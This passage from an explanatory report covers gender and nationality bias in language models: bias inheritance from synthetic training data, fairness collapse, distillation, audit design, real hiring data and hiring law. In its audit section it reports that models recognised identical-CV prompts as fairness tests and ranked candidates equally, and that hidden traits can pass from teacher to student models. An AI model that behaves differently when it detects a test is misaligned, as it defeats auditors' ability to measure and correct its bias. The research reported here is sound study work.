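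An employer who uses ChatGPT or Claude can't make this edit, because only the provider has access to the model's internal numbers. The edit may also not always work as well as it did here. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, who used a different method on two smaller models. It removed only about half of the racial bias and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. Neither team tested nationality, which would be harder to edit out because it has many categories instead of two.

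## Does the bias pass to models trained on generated text?

Bias can pass from generated text to the models trained on it, which researchers call bias inheritance. In some experiments, the bias grows as the cycle of generation and training repeats. The shift can also favour women, as it did when GPT-4o mini was trained on synthetic biographies. Most of the evidence comes from small models, and very little of it concerns nationality.

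### Why developers use synthetic data

Post-training takes large numbers of tasks with good answers, and paying people to write them is slow and expensive. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues add that the supply of suitable human-written examples online is limited. Developers therefore have models write the examples. In a method called Self-Instruct, a developer shows a model a few human-written tasks, has it write many more with answers, and trains another model, often a smaller one, on the results. Van Duijn and colleagues describe one comparison in which somewhat noisy machine-written examples worked about as well as carefully selected human ones.

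Developers also train on generated text without meaning to, because people publish it on websites that developers later copy. *ForTIFAI* (2025) cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that machines could generate most new training data by 2030.

### How bias could travel

If a model writes a thousand biographies of engineers, a new model trained on them can learn from the share that are about women. Many models invent more women than men. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, men made up less than 20% of the characters in the median occupation, whichever model wrote the stories. The models in *Generating the Modal Worker* exaggerated the existing split in male- and female-dominated jobs and also put too many women in professional jobs. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) collected 10,000 invented people from each of 12 models and found that the women clustered in care, media and creative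 work.

The balance of women and men in generated text also depends on which model writes it. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models invented people to match answers to a personality test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced mostly women, while two Llama models produced mostly men. A new model could therefore learn a different picture of the workforce depending on which model wrote its training text.

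Equal numbers of men and women in generated text would not remove every stereotype, because the wording can also be stereotyped, as it was in the PNAS study's CVs. A new model could learn from such text that women help colleagues and men lead.

Generated text can also lose rare cases. Language models tend to generate high-probability text, so unusual people and careers turn up less often than in the original data. For example, the people invented for *The Personality Trap* included no Muslims or Jews. If a later model trains on that text and generates more, the shortage gets worse. This is part of a broader problem called model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on generated text drifts away from the original data and loses its less common parts.

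Chance alone can remove a small group from generated training data. If one in 1,000 of the dentists a model describes is a Somali man, a set of 1,000 dentists' biographies has about a 37% chance of including no Somali men (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a new model trained only on that set would have no examples of them. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper, argues that marginalised communities and speakers of less common languages have the most to lose, because generated text can easily outweigh the little real text about them. On this view, the danger is that models become narrow, even if their text still makes sense.

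### An illustration of a growing skew

Invented figures show how quickly a skew in the numbers could grow. Suppose 70% of the engineers in a model's biographies are men, so the odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.33. Suppose also that each round of generating text and training on it raises these odds to the power 1.25:

new odds = (old odds)^1.25

After one round, the odds that an engineer is a man are 2.88 to 1, so about 74% of engineers are men. The share reaches 79% after two rounds and 84% after three. By the tenth round, fewer than one engineer in 2,000 is a woman.

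Temperature is one way this could happen. At a temperature of T, the software raises the odds between any two possible next words to the power 1/T, which is 1.25 for a temperature of 0.8. The figures above would follow if a single choice between "he" and "she" settled each engineer's gender and the next model learned the resulting shares exactly. At a temperature of 1, the odds don't change, so the share would stay at 70% apart from random variation. A temperature below 1 exaggerates any existing skew, so a profession with 30% men would end up with fewer, and an evenly split one would not change.

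Earlier research found a similar dependence in feedback loops, where one model's outputs become training data for later models. *Data Feedback Loops* found that the amount by which bias grew was closely linked to whether the outputs behaved like samples from the training data, as they would at a temperature of 1. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) followed such loops over several generations of models and reported losses in both performance and fairness.

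### Retraining Llama on its own biographies

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, coined the term bias inheritance and tested it directly. They retrained the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,600 short biographies of architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers. Some were real biographies from Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled with gender and profession, and the team used equal numbers of men and women. Llama wrote the others. The team varied the bias ratio:

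bias ratio = biased synthetic biographies / all biographies

They tested ratios of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. At 20%, for example, 720 of the 3,600 biographies would be Llama's own.

Six types of prompt were designed to introduce bias. Some specified a gender, an age and a culture, or gave a first name. Others described two colleagues, such as a man and a woman at the same hospital, and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". A seventh, neutral prompt asked only for a 100-word biography of someone in the profession.

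The team then tested how well the retrained model identified people's professions from their real biographies. With every type of prompt and at every ratio, its accuracy rose on men's biographies and fell on women's, which moved the equal-opportunity gap in men's favour. The model also recommended higher pay for both men and women, but the increase was larger for men with all but one type of prompt. Prompts that compared two colleagues were generally most harmful when they stated the colleagues' genders outright.

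In the hiring test, the model chose one of eight equally qualified candidates, a man and a woman from each of four name groups (Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish). After training on synthetic text, it chose Spanish names more often, especially men's, and Arabic names less often in almost every condition. The fall for Arabic names is more convincing than the differences between the Spanish and Portuguese groups, which mean little because six of the ten men's names on the two lists are the same apart from accents.

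The six biased prompts show what could happen if a developer's synthetic data were badly skewed. The neutral prompt better reflects ordinary use, yet it produced the largest disparities in the hiring test.

With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote about more women than men in every profession except architecture, yet the retrained model became worse at recognising women. More examples of female professors should have made them easier to recognise, so the number of women in the text can't explain the result by itself. Li and colleagues suspect that men dominated the model's original training text. Another possibility is that Llama's biographies of women resemble real ones less than its biographies of men do.

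The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of biased text from that of generated text in general. Li and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of real and generated biographies differed considerably in most conditions, so some of the damage may come from that mismatch and not from stereotypes. A useful control would be synthetic biographies with the genders swapped at random after Llama wrote them.

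### Repeated rounds and other models

Li and colleagues repeated the process over several rounds to see whether the bias grows. Each round mixed 3,600 real biographies with an equal amount of text from the neutral prompt. The model's accuracy eventually fell for men as well as women. Recommended pay went up for men and down for women, and the model chose Arabic names less and less often. It chose Spanish names more often, but this increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

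The direction of the change was different in some other models, all with half of the training text synthetic.

| Model | Recommended pay | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, four sizes | Rose more for men | Fewer women |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Rose more for women | More women |
| GPT-4o mini | Fell for men, rose for women | More women |

GPT-4o mini already favoured women in the screening audits by Gao and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues, so training on synthetic text may have strengthened an existing preference. Li and colleagues also attribute GPT-4o mini's shift to post-training that rewards fairness and inclusion. The DeepSeek model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its much larger R1, which suggests that later training can reverse the direction of the bias even within one model family.

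However, the direction of the bias would be hard to predict from an audit of the original model. Llama 3.1 8B slightly favoured women in the US callback audit but favoured men in the Indian one. The experiments also differed in more than the model, as the GPT-4o mini test was much larger, with 89,600 biographies in seven professions.

The Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The pay gap generally widened as the models got larger, though by less at each step. Even the largest of them is small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

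Li and colleagues trained Llama on survey answers the model itself had written from the perspective of Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture. The model then wrote stories about characters with names from those cultures. When synthetic answers made up 20% or 50% of the training data, stories about characters with Arabic names contained more negative adjectives. The share of negative adjectives fell in stories about characters with Spanish names.

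Training with synthetic data at ratios of 10% and 20% generally made the model better at detecting spam, hate speech and vulgar language, but worse at detecting misogyny, homophobia and insults. A developer who tested only the first three would conclude that the synthetic data had helped.

### Does fairness fail before ability?

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) argue in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that gender bias gets worse before the usual signs of model collapse appear. They call this fairness collapse. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 real biographies from Bias in Bios, about 990 for each of 28 professions. They then had the model write a new set of biographies, trained it on that set, and repeated this for five rounds.

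The model generated the biographies in two ways. For "seeded" text, it continued a real biography from its first 30 words or word fragments, so nearly half of the text was human-written. For "few-shot" text, it was given three real biographies from a profession and wrote a complete new one. In recursive training, each round started from the model that the previous round had produced.

To measure bias, the team gave the model real biographies that it had not trained on. It had to choose between the right profession and one related alternative, such as attorney and paralegal. They combined the results for the 28 professions into one equal-opportunity gap:

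gap = √( Σ (m − f)² / 28 )

Here m is the percentage of men in a profession whom the model recognises correctly, and f is the corresponding percentage of women. Squaring the difference counts gaps in either direction and gives extra weight to large ones.

The table compares recursive training with a control in which the model trained repeatedly on the human biographies. The first training run, on human text, is the same in all three cases. MMLU, the general knowledge test used in the salary and model-editing studies, has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

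| Training runs | Human text: gap | MMLU | Seeded text: gap | MMLU | Few-shot text: gap | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 2 | 12.6 | 40.3% | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 3 | 11.3 | 38.2% | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 4 | 12.4 | 36.3% | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 5 | 12.6 | 34.6% | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 6 | – | – | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

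With seeded text, the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4. With few-shot text, it rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5. By then, the model's accuracy on the professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and its general knowledge was no better than guessing. The smaller gap did not mean the model had become fairer, because a model that guesses does equally badly on men and women and so has no gap.

In the control, repeated training on human-written biographies did not widen the gap, so the synthetic text was probably responsible. The fall in MMLU scores is a poor sign of model collapse, because after five runs the model trained on human text had lost nearly as much general knowledge as the one trained on seeded text. Repeated training on short biographies apparently damages a small model's general knowledge whether people or a model wrote them.

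The timing only partly supports the idea that fairness declines before general ability. After one round of seeded text, the gap had widened by 2.7 points and the MMLU score had barely changed, as Proskurina and colleagues would predict. But the gap then stayed level for two rounds and jumped in the fourth, by which time the MMLU score had fallen about eight points. By the end, the model had lost more than half of its margin over random guessing on MMLU.

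Proskurina and colleagues also point out that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 16.1 to 10.6 while the gap grew. However, they measured it on each round's own training text. A model usually predicts its own writing more easily than human writing, so the drop doesn't show that the model kept its ability.

Better evidence comes from a variant in which every round started from the same early version of the model, so that damage could not build up between rounds. After five rounds, MMLU had fallen only to 39.1% with seeded text and 37.3% with few-shot text, while the gaps had reached 17.9 and 18.9. With few-shot text, the model recognised professions slightly more often than at the start. Fairness therefore got worse while ability remained fairly stable. With seeded text, though, almost all of the increase in the gap came in the first round, which looks more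 like a single jump than a self-reinforcing loop.

Two professions account for much of the increase in the overall gap in seeded recursive training. The gap in favour of male attorneys grew from 20.5 to 49 points. Since the only alternative label was "paralegal", the model must have labelled at least 48% of the female attorneys as paralegals. Among nurses, the gap in favour of women grew from 9 to 43 points, and the model must have labelled at least 42% of the male nurses as physicians. Without attorneys and nurses, the overall gap would have risen only from 13.0 to 15.6.

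The gap changed more erratically for some professions. For people who work as models, it went from 7 points in favour of men to 21 in favour of women, and ended at 24 in favour of men. This suggests that some of the change from round to round is noise.

Other tests of gender stereotypes also gave mixed results. In seeded recursive training, the score on the SoFA test doubled. The score on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical of two sentences, rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round but ended at 55.6%. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that training on synthetic biographies can widen the gap in recognising professions, but weaker evidence that it makes a model more stereotyped in general.

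### Larger training runs and other tasks

Findings on model collapse differ on how much synthetic text is dangerous. The survey *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. But *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a single large training run on a mixture of human and synthetic text did not necessarily make a model worse, and that the right mixture could help considerably. Textbook-style synthetic text did produce some signs of collapse. Both results concern general performance, so a model could benefit overall from synthetic text and still inherit the text's gender bias.

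Stronger bias in the training text doesn't always produce a worse model. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) examined a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Models often take a shortcut and answer yes when the two sentences share many words. The synthetic examples reinforced this shortcut, but the paper concludes that training on them would probably not cause significant problems. This is only indirect evidence about gender, because a shortcut about shared words is quite different from a stereotype about nurses.

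### From teacher to student

In the experiments on biographies, the models mostly trained on text they had generated. Developers also often use distillation, in which they train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student may learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word or, if the developer can't see these, from the teacher's answers alone.

A student model trained to imitate a fair teacher model, a process called distillation, is not necessarily fair. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) applied eight methods of reducing bias, defined here as reliance on misleading patterns in the data. Ordinary distillation did not reliably pass on the improvement, and students often relied on those patterns more than their teachers did. Distillation worked best when the teacher and student were similar in size. Starting the student from the teacher's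 weights, adding training examples and distilling repeatedly also helped.

General test scores may not reveal bias in a student model. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) note in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that a student can match its teacher's performance and still differ in truthfulness and ethical judgement. They suggest that the training text may contain too few examples of these behaviours, and that a small model may favour the most common patterns. Both explanations could apply to gender bias, but Shubham and colleagues did not test for it.

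A student model can even pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher model with a trait, such as a preference for cats, continued sequences of numbers. A student trained on those sequences could acquire the same trait. This happens most consistently when teacher and student come from the same original model. Whether gender bias can pass on in this way remains to be tested. If it can, deleting every mention of men and women from the synthetic text would not be enough to stop it.

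The research gap is larger for nationality. No published experiment appears to test whether different job suggestions for different nationalities pass from teacher to student. The closest evidence is the falling share of Arabic names in Li and colleagues' hiring test. A researcher could train one student on GPT-3.5's suggestions for all the countries in the laid-off friend audit and another on the same suggestions with the countries shuffled. If only the first student suggested worse jobs for Mexicans, the bias would have come from the teacher's answers.

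### Remedies

The best-established protection against model collapse is to keep human text in the training data. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), researchers have proved that adding real data in every training round reduces collapse in many kinds of model. *Context Collapse* adds that drift stays within limits if developers add synthetic text to the original human text instead of replacing it.

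Keeping original text in the training data limits the growth of the skew but doesn't prevent it. In the example of the invented engineers, men make up 70% of the engineers in the original text. If half of the biographies in every round come from that text, the share of men levels off at about 75% instead of approaching 100%.

The experimental results on bias are less encouraging than the theory on collapse. Li and colleagues included fresh human biographies in every round, and the bias still grew over the rounds they tested. Human text is also biased. In the fairness collapse experiment, the first training run on real biographies widened the gap from 10.3 to 13.2, before the model was trained on any synthetic text.

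A developer who wants to keep human text must be able to recognise it. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* warns that programs for detecting generated text can be biased against uncommon uses of language. A filter that relies on them might therefore remove human writing by people whom model collapse already threatens.

A simpler approach is to balance the groups. A developer can request the same number of men and women for each profession, or check the numbers afterwards. Gadhia and colleagues count the men and women in OLMo 3's instruction examples to see whether the numbers explain the model's later behaviour. Balancing the numbers does not correct the wording, and balancing by gender would not restore a nationality that has disappeared. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the real biographies were already balanced, but this did not protect women from the effect of the synthetic ones.

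Li and colleagues tested three other remedies:

- **Warning:** They put a sentence before each synthetic text saying that it might contain bias.
- **Masking:** They replaced names with a blank marker and gendered words with neutral ones, such as "they" for "she".
- **Alignment:** They added a penalty during training when the model's internal representations of real and synthetic text differed.

The penalty is the squared distance between two averages:

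penalty = (average for real text − average for synthetic text)²

In the test of recognising professions, all three remedies reduced the harm to women's biographies. The warning worked best overall, though it could increase the harm when the synthetic text directly compared a man with a woman. For hiring and pay, alignment worked best, especially when no more than 20% of the text was synthetic. At 50%, it did not fully undo the effect of some types of biased prompt.

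Masking was the weakest of the three methods on these gender tests, which is unsurprising if much of the bias lies in the rest of the wording. When the team used masking on GPT-4o mini, which had shifted towards women, men's recommended pay and share of hires rose, but a gap remained. Alignment compares only averages, so if synthetic text made women sound warmer and men more assertive by equal amounts, the two changes could cancel out and its penalty would not detect them.

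Other remedies change the training method or repair the finished model. *ForTIFAI* adjusts training according to the model's confidence in its predictions, and models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse. Shubham and colleagues use pairs of good and bad answers to adjust a student model after distillation, without needing the original training text. In small GPT-2 students, this improved scores for ethical judgement by 5% to 9% and for truthfulness by 2% to 5%, with little loss in the ability to predict text. A developer could try the same method with pairs of stereotyped and neutral answers.

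Models may also influence the human text that developers hope to rely on. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), students wrote biographies of men and women, and researchers scored how active and capable each person sounded. Men scored 0.117 higher than women in the control group, and 0.242 higher when students wrote with a model that the researchers had made biased. With a neutral model, the difference was 0.032 and not statistically significant. Future human text could therefore become more or less stereotyped, depending on the models people use.

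## Do these experiments predict what real users and applicants meet?

These experiments show where gender and origin can affect an answer better than they predict what a particular user or applicant will experience. Signalling the same gender in two different ways can produce opposite results, and models often detect that they are being tested. Evidence from systems in everyday use is scarce. One hiring vendor's software recommended men and women at nearly equal rates across millions of real applications, and OpenAI found few harmful gender stereotypes in replies to real ChatGPT requests. However, neither study could have detected every kind of gap that the experiments found.

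### The same group, signalled in different ways

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether it matters how a prompt reveals who the user is. They put 14.8 million prompts about health care, salaries and legal problems to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. They built the prompts from questions that Kearney and colleagues had compiled, choosing ones whose right answer doesn't depend on gender or race. As cues, they used names, direct statements and earlier chatbot conversations. To signal race, they also rewrote the questions in African American English.

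For each prompt, they measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue. They then checked whether two cues for the same group moved the answers in the same way. A correlation of 1 would mean the cues were interchangeable. The table gives the figures for race, and the results for gender were similar.

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
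| Conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and direct statements | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

When the cue was of the same kind, the changes in answers to Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98. When different kinds of cue signalled the same group, the correlation averaged only 0.66. Much of a cue's effect is therefore unrelated to the group it signals. For example, a conversation makes the prompt four to seven times as long and its language more complex. Adding almost anything to a prompt can change the answer, which is also a reason to distrust comparisons with a version that has no cue, like the odd baseline in the audit by Salinas and colleagues.

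The direction of the gender gap also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, women had the better average outcome with one cue and men had it with another, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. This happened with salary advice in all three models, though the differences were small. Depending on the cue, GPT-5.2 recommended between 0.1% less and 0.7% more to women than to men, or between $100 less and $700 more on a $100,000 salary. Llama's range was wider, from 2.4% less to 0.7% more.

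An auditor who relied on a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about gender 22.6% of the time. Results from names always matched the majority, but this is weaker support for using names than it seems, because three of the seven cues were lists of names with almost identical effects, and these largely determined the majority.

Models may also fail to detect a cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from a direct statement, 9% to 36% of the time from a first name, depending on the list of names, and less than 1% of the time from an earlier conversation. OLMo 2 never identified them from names. The team did not test this for gender, which most first names reveal more clearly than race.

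Later work by Neplenbroek and colleagues, cited by Tonneau and colleagues, makes it more plausible that the small pay gaps in Kearney and colleagues' study came from what the conversations were about. In that work, the topic of an earlier conversation was an important predictor of the advice that followed.

### When a test looks like a test

An employer's software normally compares people whose CVs differ in many ways. An audit that shows a model four copies of one CV under four names is much less realistic. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, examined how much such design choices matter. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates.

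They started from Lukk's 2026 study of decisions about charitable aid. In that study, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of these applicants when ranking requests side by side. If models generally did this, it could explain many of the contradictions between hiring audits.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal. None of the 36 group comparisons they had planned before collecting data was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Their main test concerned race. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale than those with White names, about half the gap Lukk found, and passed the yes-or-no test 0.2 percentage points less often.

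Vohra and Ravikiran found no detectable difference between rating and ranking. They did find a position effect comparable to those of demographics. Being listed first had an effect of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings, though the comparison is too imprecise to establish that position mattered more. The November 2026 pain-management audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, incorrectly describes their study as showing that the choice between rating and ranking had effects comparable to those of demographics.

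The models ranked four candidates with identical applications equally every time. They also gave equal ranks when applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal ranking doesn't appear to come from special caution about race. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models called both versions a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the applications varied in quality, they never ranked all the candidates equally, and they mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time.

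An audit that allows ties between identical CVs may find no bias in a model that would show bias in real screening. Most of the larger CV audits avoid this problem by showing the model one CV at a time or making it choose between two different ones. It is unknown whether the models recognised those audits as tests.

Vohra and Ravikiran also describe a false alarm in their own data. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to be at a disadvantage of 0.32, but they then noticed that the Black and White names in that smaller sample had appeared on different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect was 0.01.

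### What a null result with names leaves open

If an audit finds no difference between names, any difference in how the models treated those names on that task was too small for the audit to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran's least sensitive test could detect only differences of at least 0.22 standard deviations, so it would easily miss a gap as small as the 4.8-point one in the PNAS study. Their yes-or-no hiring test was far more precise, but they used only 12 job applications as templates, too few to show what happens in particular occupations.

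Finding no gender difference with names also doesn't mean there would be none if the prompt stated the person's gender. Results differed somewhat between names and stated gender in both Rozado's paired test and the pay suggestions in the PNAS study.

Stating a person's identity doesn't always make a difference, though. The pain-management audit gave 24 configurations of 17 models the same medical cases, with the patient's race and sex either stated or implied by a name. The researchers had expected names to expose a bias that direct statements might suppress. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, and pain ratings were practically equal across groups. The evidence on opioid decisions is weaker because the first of the two experiments could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Judging pain is also a very different task from suggesting a salary.

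A null result with names is even weaker evidence against nationality bias. The name Maria Hernandez doesn't indicate that an applicant needs a visa or trained abroad, while a message saying that she must return to Mexico suggests at least that she needs a visa. So a model could score Latino and Anglo names alike, as Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache found, and still suggest worse jobs to someone who mentions Mexico.

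Which cue is more relevant depends on how the model is used. Recruiters usually see a name, and in some countries also a stated nationality. People who ask a chatbot about work after losing a job abroad may well mention where they are from, because it affects their options.

### Four million real applications

Some of the best evidence on automated hiring in practice comes from pymetrics, whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

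The software, which was not a language model, assessed applicants through short online games rather than CVs. The games measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The program then recommended applicants or advised against them.

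Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 80% and the difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applications recommended | 55.1% | 55.7% |
| Positions with adverse impact | 17 (1.75%) | 1 (0.10%) |
| Group's applications to those positions | 4,825 (0.56%) | 194 (0.02%) |

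Large gender gaps were therefore rare, but nearly all of them put women at a disadvantage. The figures may not apply to other screening software, because the company tried to remove bias from each program before using it. Also, more than half of the applicants did not give their gender.

Race had a much larger effect, but it did not show in the overall averages. With all positions pooled, no racial group fell below the 80% level. When positions were analyzed separately, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the team's plain-language summary, describes the 25.9% as a share of applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications.

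The data also contain an intersectional bias. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women, while hardly any applications from women overall went to positions with an adverse impact on women. The test for Black women was somewhat stricter because it compared them with the most successful combination of race and gender. The study did not compare recommendation rates by country, so it offers no evidence on nationality.

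Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on the applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to large US employers, and found about as many complete rejections as independent decisions would produce. The contrast supports Bone and colleagues' worry that different employers' models could reject the same people. However, pymetrics reused each person's game results for later applications for up to 330 days, which a language model reading a new CV would not do.

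### Names in real ChatGPT requests

In OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues took the first messages of real ChatGPT chats and had six of the company's models answer them again under different user names. The names were a realistic cue because ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier chats. Another model compared pairs of replies and judged whether a difference reinforced a harmful stereotype. Its judgements about gender agreed closely with those of human raters.

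Random variation produces some differences that fit a stereotype and some that go against it, so the team subtracted the rate of the second kind from the rate of the first. The remaining rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs overall for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo when users asked for a story. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The team found no significant gender difference in the quality of the replies.

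In one example, a user asks for projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often the model chose each meaning varied with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" projects to "some" projects, the difference disappeared. This fits a pattern in the job and pay experiments, where gender or nationality seemed to matter most when the prompt left the model something to guess.

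The low rate is compatible with the gaps that Born and colleagues found in negotiation advice. Gender has little bearing on many everyday requests, such as debugging code. Comparing replies in pairs is also a poor way to find small differences in pay, because a judge who sees $135,000 in one reply and $140,000 in the other has little reason to call the difference a stereotype.

Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledge that their method misses bias linked to differences in what groups write about and how, since both versions of a request have the same text. They tested names associated with gender and race, not nationality. The chats were private, so other researchers can copy the method but cannot check the results.

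The study also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards preferred answers. Across several tasks, the biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. Post-training can therefore reduce stereotypes in conversation, although Wang, Shen and Thaler found that it increases the preference for women in hiring.

OpenAI still uses a version of this test. In its system card, or safety report, for the GPT-5.6 model family, OpenAI describes more than 600 short conversations in which the user gives a typically male or female name and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. The GPT-5.5 system card also includes a first-person fairness evaluation.

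The company chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini, and it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. These prompts make it easy to track the same problem from one model to the next. But the test would miss any biases a new model has on requests that GPT-4o mini handled well. Dividing by ten is also only a rough adjustment, and it gives little information about bias in a specific use such as salary advice.

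### Do people follow biased recommendations or correct them?

A biased score affects an applicant only if someone acts on it or the software rejects people automatically. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people working without AI selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When a racially biased AI made recommendations, they selected the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. The experiment did not test gender bias, but if recruiters respond to it in the same way, leaving the final decision to a person would offer applicants little protection.

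Evidence from real hiring is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates, but also one in which people who used algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory decisions than people who didn't. Recruiters don't always follow a ranking. When there are few applications, they may shortlist people from its bottom half 18% to 31% of the time. But departing from a ranking won't necessarily correct its bias, since the recruiter may be biased too.

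Human reviewers also can't help applicants they never see. The average pymetrics position attracted 2,404 applications, and the software advised against about 42% of them, or roughly 1,000. Bommasani and colleagues consider it very likely that employers rejected these applicants without further review, though they had no data on the final decisions. A recruiter who checks only the recommended candidates may notice that some are weak, but won't learn that the software advised against a similar woman. Even a recruiter who reads every file might miss the bias, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal it, as Karvonen and Marks found.

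Less is known about whether job seekers follow biased advice. The students who wrote biographies with a biased model seem to have absorbed some of its bias. But job seekers have money at stake and may know the advertised pay range, so it is hard to guess how much biased advice would influence them.

### Legal duties and the problem with averages

The EU AI Act classifies software intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers of this software and employers who use it will have duties that include risk management and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment. A general chatbot that tells a job seeker what salary to request probably falls outside the high-risk category,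 because its purpose is not recruitment.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's 2023 rules call for impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by nationality. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers can decide whether it applies to them.

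US federal law also allows claims over hiring practices that disadvantage one gender, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. An impact ratio below 80% can prompt an investigation but does not prove the employer broke the law. A 2025 executive order put claims over unintentional discrimination under scrutiny, and its effect on enforcement is unclear.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a large supplier of hiring software, tests whether the supplier, as well as the employer, can be responsible for discrimination. In July 2024, a federal court in California accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its tools. In May 2025, the court allowed an age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The argument about suppliers could also matter for claims about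 gender and national origin.

An audit of averages would probably miss a gap confined to a few occupations. Suppose a supplier's software screens applicants for 100 jobs, and equal numbers of men and women apply for each. It passes 58% of the men for every job and 58% of the women for 95 of the jobs, but only 40% of the women for the other five. The impact ratio is 69% in those five jobs, well below the warning level, but 98% across all 100. Gaps in opposite directions, like those in the PNAS study, would be even harder to detect because they offset each other in the average.

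The official example for New York's law appears to pool a supplier's data across positions and even employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors examine each position separately. This would reveal the gaps in the example's five jobs but could still miss smaller ones. If 58% of men and 53.2% of women pass, a gap as large as the one in the PNAS study, the impact ratio is about 92%, well above 80%.

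A single position may also have too few applicants for a reliable result. If applicants reported their gender at the same rates as pymetrics applicants, an average position would have about 470 women and 680 men with known gender. A standard test would then have just over a one-in-three chance of detecting a gap of 4.8 percentage points.

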